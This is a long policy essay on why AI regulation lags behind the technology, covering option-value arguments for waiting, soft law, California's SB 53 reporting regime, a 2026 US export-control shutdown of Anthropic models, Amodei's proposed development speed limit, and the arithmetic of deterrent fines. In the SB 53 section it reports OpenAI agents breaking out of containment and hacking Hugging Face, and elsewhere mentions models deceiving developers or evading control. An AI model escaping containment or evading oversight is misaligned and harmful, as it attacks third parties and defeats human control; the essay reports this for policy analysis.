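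Other politicians have tried to stop the states from regulating at all. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it 99 to 1. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat published a milder draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In exchange, the draft would require audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A governor can also delay regulation alone, as Newsom did when his veto of SB 1047 put off California's law by a year.

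This is good evidence that politics causes some of the delay, but much weaker evidence that industry money does. Both sides spent on the Bores race, so the result can't show what effect either side's spending had. Industry spending also had poor results in November. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts the combined spending of cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million and finds that most of their spending in competitive races supported losing candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans AI super PACs supported lost.

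Not all lobbying aims to prevent regulation. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in one quarter, and that AI safety standards were among the subjects its lobbyists worked on. Rinehart points out that companies often want a federal law because following one clear rule costs less than dealing with many state rules and lawsuits. Dickinson concludes from the same fact that the biggest companies will shape any new rules to suit themselves. That is a fair reason to read a bill carefully, but it doesn't favour doing nothing, since a company that can capture a regulator can presumably also block a bill.

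Politics can't explain all of the lag either, as the EU's unfinished technical standards show. Where politics is the cause, the speed of AI still makes the delay more harmful. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of task that AI can finish would grow tenfold during a one-year veto. A deliberate delay can also be a bad choice. The political explanation does change the remedy, because a faster way of drafting rules is little use to a legislature that doesn't want them.

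### What waiting is worth

Rinehart's main argument comes from finance. A company that might build a factory has what economists call a real option, the right but not the obligation to invest later. Investing now uses up the option, so the company should count the loss of the option as a cost. Rinehart says a regulator is in the same position. It can act now or keep its authority in reserve until it understands the problem better.

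An invented example shows when waiting is better than acting now. A rule costs 10 and would prevent a harm of 40, but there is only a 50% chance that the danger is real. Acting now is worth 10 on average (half of 40, minus 10). Suppose the regulator instead waits until it knows whether the danger is real. If it isn't, the regulator saves the cost of the rule. If it is, the regulator adopts the rule and gains 30, unless the harm has already happened, which has probability *w*. Waiting is then worth half of 30 × (1 − *w*), or 15 × (1 − *w*), so it is better than acting now if *w* is below one third.

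That is a generous margin, and it explains why waiting is often sensible for ordinary risks. The margin shrinks quickly as the harm grows:

| Harm if the danger is real | Chance that it is real | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Waiting wins if *w* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 10 | 15 × (1 − *w*) | 33% |
| 400 | 50% | 190 | 195 × (1 − *w*) | 2.6% |
| 400 | 10% | 30 | 39 × (1 − *w*) | 23% |
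| 4,000 | 10% | 390 | 399 × (1 − *w*) | 2.3% |

In general, if *p* is the chance that the danger is real, *c* the cost of the rule and *H* the harm, waiting is better when *w* is less than ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × *c* / (*H* − *c*). A regulator that waits can save at most the cost of an unnecessary rule, which doesn't depend on the size of the harm, but the loss it risks grows with the harm. People who think AI catastrophes are unlikely can fairly reply that a lower probability makes waiting more attractive, as the third row shows, though a large enough harm cancels that advantage.

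To convert *w* into time, suppose a real danger has a 5% chance of striking in any year. With a harm of 40, the regulator can justify waiting almost eight years, about as long as the AI Act will have taken from white paper to high-risk duties. With a harm of 400 and even odds that the danger is real, it can justify waiting only about six months.

The example also assumes that the regulator learns the truth by waiting. If it learns nothing, waiting can't beat acting now. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, a 2026 text on economic modelling, reaches a similar result for climate policy. Waiting can be best when knowledge comes quickly and damage comes slowly, while early action is better when knowledge comes slowly and damage comes quickly. AI doesn't fit either case neatly, because researchers learn a lot about each model, but developers hold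 much of the evidence and the next model may behave differently.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers the related question of when to add an extra period of safety research to AI development. Waiting until models are stronger helps only if stronger models make the research more productive and earlier findings would have become outdated. Even then, the risk in the meantime can outweigh the gain.

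Rinehart argues, in response to people worried about existential risk, that detection matters more than prevention. That seems right only for dangers that give a warning early enough for someone to act. The example understates the delay regulators face, because it assumes a rule takes effect on the day they choose it. A real regulator that waits for the facts before it starts drafting adds the drafting time to the delay. One that drafts while it learns can avoid much of that extra time without committing itself to anything.

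### Harm and rules that are hard to undo

The idea that waiting has value predates its use against AI bills, and it began as an argument for caution about developing land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considered irreversible damage to the environment. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the basic model, in which society can preserve a piece of land or develop it, now or later. Development is permanent, and people will learn more over time about what each choice is worth.

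Suppose a dam is equally likely to be worth 20 more or 20 less than the valley it floods, and people will learn which next year. Building it now yields an average gain of zero. Waiting yields an average of 10, because people will build the dam only in the good case. That 10 is the option value. In symbols, if *B*₀ and *B*₁ are the future benefits of preserving and developing, it is E[max(*B*₀, *B*₁)] − max(E[*B*₀], E[*B*₁]), where E means the average over what people might learn. The option value is never negative, and Fisher proves that it is mathematically the same as the real option in finance.

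Rinehart therefore uses the same mathematics as Arrow and Fisher but applies it to a different decision. Arrow and Fisher wanted society to hold off on building on the land, because that step couldn't be reversed. For AI, the closest equivalent is releasing a dangerous model or publishing its weights. If a government waits to regulate while developers go ahead, society hasn't kept its options open in Arrow and Fisher's sense. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) treats research itself as irreversible, since people who have learned to build a bomb will always know how.

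Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model this problem in *Technology Speed Limits*. People learn about a technology by scaling it up, which they can't undo, and by letting time pass, which delays the benefits. The company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator changes as it learns. This is a real alternative to both a fixed rule and no rule, but it assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap. Computing thresholds have become outdated, which suggests that even measuring scale would be hard.

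Rules can be hard to undo as well. Pindyck (1998) observes in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* that environmental policy has two kinds of irreversibility, which "work in opposite directions". Lasting damage is a reason to act early, while the money companies spend to comply with a rule and can't recover is a reason to wait. The second effect can be large. In Pindyck's simplest model, if the social cost of pollution moves up or down at random by about 20% a year, with no trend and a 4% discount rate, the government should wait until that cost is twice what ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require. But pollution in this model does its damage gradually, so a delay never risks a sudden, total loss.

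Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, adds political inflexibility to the unrecoverable costs and notes that the two together often matter more than the permanence of environmental damage. OSHA's record gives this some support, since the agency left most of the standards it adopted in the early 1970s unchanged for four decades. But the EU took about eight months to postpone duties in its AI Act.

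In the worked example, if the regulator could repeal a mistaken rule and recover the full cost of 10, acting now would be worth 15 and waiting could never be worth more. The advantage of waiting comes entirely from costs that can't be recovered. If half the cost is recoverable, waiting is better only when *w* is below one sixth, half the original limit. This supports Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse.

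Suppose instead that a mistaken rule is so hard to repeal that it causes a loss of 30. For a harm of 40, acting now is worth nothing on average, and waiting is clearly better. For a harm of 400, with even odds that it is real, waiting is still better only if *w* is below 7.7%. The difficulty of repealing a bad rule is therefore a strong objection to hasty regulation of moderate risks, but a much weaker one when the possible harm is extreme.

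Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, cautions in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that irreversible harms can follow from every option in a decision. A rule that delays a life-saving medicine causes deaths that repealing it later cannot undo. Such losses count against the rule, and if they are large enough, waiting to regulate can be right even when the danger is extreme.

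## Rules and powers designed to act sooner

Regulators can't safely wait long when the possible harm is extreme, so lawmakers have looked for ways to have a rule, or at least a power to intervene, ready earlier. Most of the designs move a decision from a slow institution, such as a legislature or a standards committee, to an agency, a private auditor or the company itself. This usually sacrifices some certainty or public control.

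### Codes of practice and other soft law

Soft law consists of guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that bypass the legislature and that courts don't enforce directly. Gary Marchant, who helped popularize the term "pacing problem", defended soft law in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). Some 15 years earlier, he had heard people insist that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, and the United States still had no such law when he wrote. Soft law can also carry penalties. Top academic journals, for example, won't publish stem cell research unless the scientists show that they follow agreed standards.

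Marchant's own data are less encouraging. He and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programs on AI and assessed them against more than 100 criteria. About two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that the program did what it promised. Marchant also concedes that guidelines work better when every company gains from following them, but some AI guidelines would reduce profits.

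Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks competition can help spread safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. This is plausible for inexpensive practices, but Amodei also calls for legislation in the same essay.

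The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is a stronger kind of soft law because a binding statute backs it. The AI Act states the duties broadly, and a company can use the code to show that it complies until formal standards exist. Independent experts began drafting the code in September 2024, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline but three weeks before the duties began. Writing technical standards has delayed the high-risk duties, and the code shortened that stage for general-purpose models. Signing is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has to show compliance another way.

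The US federal government has relied on promises without such a statute to back them. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that in early June 2026 President Trump signed an order letting the government vet advanced models for up to a month before release, if developers chose to take part. On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Arnold & Porter's law firm advisory *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

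Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

The first of these deadlines falls 93 days after the signing, while the average OSHA standard took 93 months. The drawbacks of this speed are that the companies are to hire auditors a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, and that the deadline is a promise rather than a legal requirement. Such promises can still gain some legal force, because, as Marchant notes, courts may hold a company liable for ignoring principles that its industry has accepted.

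A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) goes further, calling on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a joint framework for pacing development, which third parties could verify. Without verification, each laboratory would suspect the others of cheating. An agreement among competitors to slow down might break competition law unless the government approved it.

### Broad duties and adjustable thresholds

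Lawmakers can shorten the bargaining over a bill by stating a general duty and leaving the details to an agency, but the delay may then move to the agency. Congress gave OSHA wide authority over workplace safety in 1970, and the agency then took a long time to write rules. The same statute also requires employers, without any further rules, to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. But to enforce this duty, OSHA has to prove in each case that the hazard was recognized and that the employer had a feasible way to reduce it. That would be hard to prove for a danger that first appeared in an AI model released last month.

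The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a related problem in a proposal from OpenAI, which depends on definitions of thresholds and on institutions to assess models. Most of these don't exist yet, and policymakers would have to create many of them. A broad statute can therefore pass quickly but change little for years, unless it also sets deadlines and funds staff.

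The U.S. Supreme Court made this design riskier in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), when it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but it now has to do so clearly.

Letting an agency change a law's thresholds speeds up updates once the law is in force. An early draft of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General redefine a "large developer" through rulemaking, according to a California State Assembly analysis (2025). Under the final law, a state department only recommends new definitions to the legislature. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that this is tolerable in California, whose legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, but not at the federal level, because Congress can take years to update a law even when most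 members agree. The group wants a federal agency to be able to change which developers the law covers and which incidents they must report.

That seems right, although an agency that can tighten a threshold can also loosen it or leave it alone. The European Commission has so far not changed its own computing threshold.

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework that would instead cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, using revenue and spending thresholds to identify very large developers. A capability threshold doesn't become outdated when training gets cheaper, but someone has to measure the capability, and METR has found that this is getting harder.

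### What California's reporting law found in its first year

SB 53 postpones deciding what safe development requires until facts have been collected. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, presents this as a response to an "evidence dilemma", the choice between regulating too early and waiting too long. The law relies on developers to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims.

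Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describe most of the duties that SB 53 imposes. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* adds the duties that cover models a company uses internally. Some of the law's duties apply only to large developers.

| What the developer provides | When | Who sees it |
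|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Updated every year | The public |
| Report on a model's abilities, limits and risk assessments | Before releasing or modifying the model | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state, in confidence |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state, which publishes anonymized totals from 2027 |

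New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

Incident reporting under SB 53 has had a poor start. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the incident didn't meet the law's threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is probably because the law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a separate category covers some models that deceive their developers. A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators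 had narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm.

This is a serious defect in a law meant to gather evidence. A near miss can reveal a danger before it kills anyone, which is why NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976. California could require reports of near misses without penalizing the near misses themselves.

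In August, OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On September 18, Governor Newsom ordered agencies to prepare new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The plans were to cover mandatory independent verification, auditors inside companies, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The agencies had until November 16 to make recommendations. California started revising its approach within nine months of SB 53 taking effect, but after an incident that the law hadn't required anyone to report.

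The number of incidents developers have reported isn't public. The state's first annual summary isn't due until 2027, and it will be anonymized. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the expert report that shaped SB 53, told CalMatters (2025) that the law's effect would depend heavily on the agencies enforcing it and the resources they receive. The Carnegie report reaches a similar conclusion a year later, and recommends that California strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 was quick to pass and easy to copy, but it isn't yet clear whether the state has learned much from it that it wouldn't have learned otherwise.

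### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies. The government would decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum level of some risk, and every AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator and follow its requirements. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of controlling the risk, and the government would revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve those results.

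Having private firms set tests and inspect AI companies would speed up both the writing of technical standards and the hiring of inspectors. A private firm can revise a test without a formal rulemaking and offer salaries that a government can't. Insurers could do similar work for their customers. But each company would choose its own inspector, and might choose whichever is easiest to satisfy. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later failed.

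Hadfield and Clark rely on the licence to prevent this, so the government must be able to tell strict regulators from lenient ones. It could compare accident rates for common harms, but catastrophes are so rare that a lenient regulator and a strict one could both have perfect records for years. The government would have to judge the regulators by indirect evidence, for example by running its own tests on a sample of the models they had approved.

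California has adopted a weaker version. Under SB 813, Moses explains, the state will give credentials to "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to use one. If someone later sues a developer that passed an audit, the court can consider the audit without treating it as conclusive. The criteria for choosing these organizations are due by May 1, 2027. Another law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register and meet independence standards from 2029, but it doesn't require developers to get audits either. Illinois's compulsory audits don't begin until 2028, so licensed verifiers for frontier AI have no track record yet.

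### Powers to stop a model

A government with the power to stop a model can respond to a danger that no rule anticipated, but it still has to discover the danger in time and identify which model poses it.

The European Commission has had such a power over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model and restrict its access to the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Stan points out that a developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and accept binding commitments instead, which makes mistakes less likely but could take time.

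Stan also writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, so the Commission may have no power over a model that a company uses only internally. This is a large gap for catastrophic risk, because a model can escape or be stolen before anyone sells it.

The United States has no law written for stopping dangerous AI models, but in June 2026 its government stopped two within hours. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a widely available model, and Mythos 5, a stronger version with tightly limited access, on Tuesday, June 9, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). That Friday afternoon, the government directed the company to prevent foreign nationals from using them, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.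 Anthropic took both models offline the same day, presumably because it couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones.

The directive was an export control from the Commerce Department, whose main authority for such controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the department's regulations, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. The act exempts the department's decisions from the public comment and most of the court review that apply to ordinary federal rules, which helps explain how the department could act so quickly.

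According to Anthropic, the directive didn't specify the security concern. Chow reports that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department had lifted the controls by July 1, 19 days after imposing them, and that the company still had no explanation. Zafar links the restrictions to an earlier Pentagon decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which suggests a different motive.

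In this episode, existing powers worked faster than any new law could have. Their success depended on the developer being American, complying at once, and running the models on servers it could switch off. The same order would not have recalled published weights, and export controls are not designed for danger from a company's own American staff or customers.

The secrecy also limited what the intervention could achieve. A developer that doesn't know what is wrong can't reliably fix it, other developers can't check whether they have the same problem, and outsiders can't judge whether the 19 days prevented any harm. Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

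### Amodei's proposal

Anthropic had asked for a power of that kind before the directive arrived. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, says the government should be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, while avoiding "overly broad or heavy-handed" power. The Institute for Security and Technology compares Anthropic's plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft, and notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal couldn't block a release.

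By October the company had shown lawmakers a draft bill, as Politico first reported. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) describes its main steps. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models. They would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report any imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. A court could then halt the model at the department's request.

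Amodei's November outline goes further, proposing five elements for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators with employee-like access inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, explains that the government could block a training run as well as a release. To pace the frontier, an agency would hold back models that reached a dangerous level of capability without matching safeguards. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train, because the agency could act even if no harm was imminent. That would cover a danger inside the company, which the EU's power may not.

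The speed limit, the most unusual element, would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. During the wait, researchers would have to use older models for this work, and evaluators would have time to study the new one. Amodei is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which each model speeds up the development of its successor. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

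Unlike the other designs, which try to make government faster, this one slows the technology, though only modestly. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of task that AI can finish grows by about 46% in 60 days and 77% in 90, so the developer would lose less than one doubling even if all progress stopped during the wait, which it wouldn't. Inspectors could do a lot of testing in 90 days, but no legislature could write a law in that time, so the wait is useful only if someone already has the power to act on the results.

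Enforcing the wait would be difficult. The law would have to specify how much stronger a model must be to trigger it, and an outsider can't easily see which model helped an engineer write a piece of code. This may be why Amodei also wants evaluators inside the companies.

Anthropic has itself adopted a wait of only 14 days, though its chief executive recommends at least 60. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Reuters attributes the shorter wait to the need to balance safety against pressure from investors and rivals. If so, the gap between what the chief executive recommends and what the company has adopted is good evidence for making the rule binding.

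OpenAI's leaders called for limits on AI on the same day as Amodei. According to Parekh, OpenAI had also paused the training of its most capable models in September. But its leaders' essay gives government no role and proposes no waiting period or enforcement.

None of this is close to becoming law. Republicans in Congress have done little to regulate AI development (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but Trump could veto a bill.

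### Objections to faster rules and powers

Rules that lawmakers write quickly or leave open tend to be vague, which makes them hard to follow and easy to abuse. Vagueness is a minor problem in a reporting duty, because a cautious developer will at worst send the state some unnecessary reports. It matters much more in a power to shut down a product. Anthropic's October draft is precise, but because it requires an "imminent" risk, it might prevent the government from acting on a model that had shown dangerous abilities only in tests. California's narrow definition of an incident had a similar effect. The EU's combination of a broad duty and a detailed code seems a better compromise, since companies know one reliable way to comply and the Commission can still deal with dangers the code missed.

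Most of these designs also depend on the companies' own expertise. Developers have a reason to present their models favourably. Moses says their risk reports consistently underestimate threats, though that claim is too sweeping without a systematic comparison. Independent experts are scarce. Since the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

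The usual reply is to place evaluators inside companies. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, compares the idea to bank supervision, in which government examiners work on site. But access is of little use if nobody acts on what the evaluators find. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them.

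A government could also use its power against a company it dislikes. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and threatens constitutionally protected expression. The June directive supports this concern. It also weakens the case against including a power to stop models in AI legislation, because the government can already stop a model without explaining why. A new statute could require written reasons and a quick hearing. Court review could also be quick, since federal judges can grant temporary restraining orders within a day in urgent cases. But the statute would limit arbitrary action only if Congress also restricted the government's existing powers. The October draft apparently tries to do so by barring other agencies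 from suspending models under its framework.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). The phrase means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. Sacks says fears about AI are "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He would rely on product liability instead of requiring approval (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026).

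Some supporters of regulation share part of this concern. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Parts of the October draft justify this suspicion, because the bill would let companies pay their own evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the result, and would override some state requirements on disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluation.

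The November outline is harder to dismiss as regulatory capture. Parekh reports that Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. The waiting period would most restrict the companies with the strongest models, giving rivals time to catch up. But the cost of testing and audits is harder for small developers to bear. SB 53 addresses this by requiring less of developers with under $500 million in revenue, and a federal law could do the same.

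Sacks's alternative avoids the danger that companies will write their own safety rules, since courts would decide what they owed. But liability deters least when the harm is larger than a company could pay for, and a power to stop a model is meant to prevent exactly those harms.

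## How fines deter, and why they weaken as the harm grows

How large a fine must be to deter a company depends on what the fine punishes. A fine for causing a catastrophe would have to be larger than almost any company could pay, but a fine for skipping a precaution can be hundreds of times smaller and still work.

### Becker's rule

The economist Gary Becker set out the theory in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats offenders as people who compare what they would gain from an offence with what they expect to lose. A fine deters them less when they have a good chance of escaping it. To make a company take the full harm into account, the fine must therefore equal the harm divided by the chance that the state catches the company and makes it pay.

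In the notation used earlier, society wants to minimise *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Suppose the state imposes a fine *F* with probability *q* after a harm. The company then minimises *x + p(x)qF*. The two sums are equal when *qF = h*, or *F = h/q*.

If the state has only a one-half chance of fining a developer after a catastrophe, a fine equal to the harm can be too small. The developer whose $300 million precaution would halve a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe would expect to pay $500 million a year in fines without the precaution (1% × ½ × $100 billion). With it, the developer would expect to pay $250 million in fines and $300 million for the precaution, so it would save $50 million a year by doing nothing. A $200 billion fine would double the expected fines to $1 billion without the precaution and $500 million with it. The developer would then gain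 $200 million a year by taking the precaution, the same as society would. Any fine above $120 billion would be enough to make the developer take this precaution, but if the fine were below $200 billion, it would still refuse some more expensive precautions that society would want.

Becker noticed that fines cost society little, because the money only changes hands, while police and inspectors use up real resources. A government could therefore save money by catching fewer offenders and fining each one more. This doesn't help with extreme harms, because the fines become impractically large. Under Becker's rule, the fine equals the harm divided by the chance of imposing it, so a $100 billion harm with a one-in-ten chance of a fine would require a fine of $1 trillion. Much smaller harms can also require impractical fines. With even odds of a fine, a $6.5 billion harm would require a fine of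 $13 billion, about equal to OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

### Fining the breach instead of the harm

The state can also fine the developer for leaving out a required precaution, whether or not anything goes wrong. The fine needed to deter the breach then doesn't depend on the size of the catastrophe. The developer saves $300 million a year by breaking the rule. If the state has a one-half chance of catching and fining each year's breach, any fine above $600 million makes the expected fine larger than the savings. In general, the fine must exceed *s/q*, where *s* is what the company saves and *q* is now the chance of a fine for the breach.

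The best argument for using fines against catastrophes is that the fine can be relatively small. Here it is $600 million, less than a three-hundredth of $200 billion. That is enough because the developer risks the fine every year, not only in the rare year when the breach ends in disaster. Shavell made the general point in a 1993 article on law enforcement that a company that could never pay for the harm may still be able to pay a fine for the dangerous act. The state can also collect the money while the company and the courts are still functioning.

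But this kind of fine still depends on a timely rule, and inspectors must find breaches at companies where nothing has visibly gone wrong. That may be difficult, because a skipped test leaves no victims and is much easier to miss than a $100 billion disaster. If inspectors catch only one breach in ten, the fine has to exceed $3 billion to deter companies.

Bigger dangers also justify more expensive precautions, so a developer saves more by breaking the rule. Delaying a release by three months could cost a leading developer billions of dollars in sales and let a rival overtake it. If the delay costs $5 billion and the developer has a 50% chance of being fined, the fine must exceed $10 billion to deter it. Fines for breaches therefore also weaken as the danger grows, though much more slowly than fines for harm.

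### What current laws threaten

The EU's AI Act sets the largest fines now in force specifically for frontier developers. Its *Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

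American penalties are fixed sums. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives the same amounts for Illinois. An earlier text of the Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, also charges developers $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement.

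Two bills in the U.S. Senate would impose daily fines. The bill Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September 2026 would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill would fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying advanced systems without complying, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

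The table compares these penalties with the last full-year revenue of OpenAI ($13 billion) and Google's parent company, Alphabet ($403 billion). The figures for daily penalties are based on one violation that lasts a year.

| Law or bill | Penalty | Share of OpenAI's 2025 revenue | Share of Alphabet's 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of turnover | 3% ($390 million) | 3% ($12 billion) |
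| California SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | 0.008% | 0.0002% |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | Up to $1 million | 0.008% | 0.0002% |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | Up to $3 million each | 0.02% | 0.0007% |
| Schatz-Warner bill | Up to $91 million a year | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| Hawley bill | At least $365 million a year | 2.8% | 0.09% |

None of these penalties comes close to $200 billion. Even Alphabet's maximum under the AI Act, if the Commission counts the whole group's turnover, is 6% of that.

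The AI Act's maximum fines do much better against the $600 million needed to punish a breach. Alphabet's maximum is 20 times that amount. OpenAI's is below $600 million based on its 2025 revenue. It would reach that amount once annual revenue reached $20 billion, and the company said its annualised revenue had passed that level by the end of 2025. If a breach has a 50% chance of being fined, a cap of 3% of annual revenue deters only breaches that save less than 1.5% of annual revenue, or about five and a half days of sales. That is enough to deter a developer from skipping a lot of testing and security work, but not from breaking the rules to avoid a long delay to an important model. The Commission's power to restrict a model may worry developers more, since several months without European customers could cost more than the fine.

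The state penalties are far too small to enforce an expensive precaution. A $1 million fine equals about 40 minutes of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) raises the question of whether that sum deters companies with revenues far above the laws' $500 million threshold. It doesn't deter them from skipping the $300 million precaution, because California would need to charge 600 separate violations to reach the necessary $600 million. A small fine can still enforce a cheap duty. If an incident report costs $200,000 to prepare, a $1 million fine outweighs the saving from not filing as long as the chance of a fine is above 20%. However, the bad publicity or lawsuits that follow a report may cost the company more than preparing it.

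Schatz and Warner's bill would do better only if prosecutors could charge several violations at once. A single violation lasting a year would cost the developer at most $91 million, so the developer would save money by skipping the precaution even if it was certain to be fined. If the chance of a fine was 50%, seven simultaneous violations would be enough to make taking the precaution less expensive. With Hawley's minimum fine, the expected penalty would exceed the saving if the chance of a fine was above 82%, and a court could impose more than the minimum.

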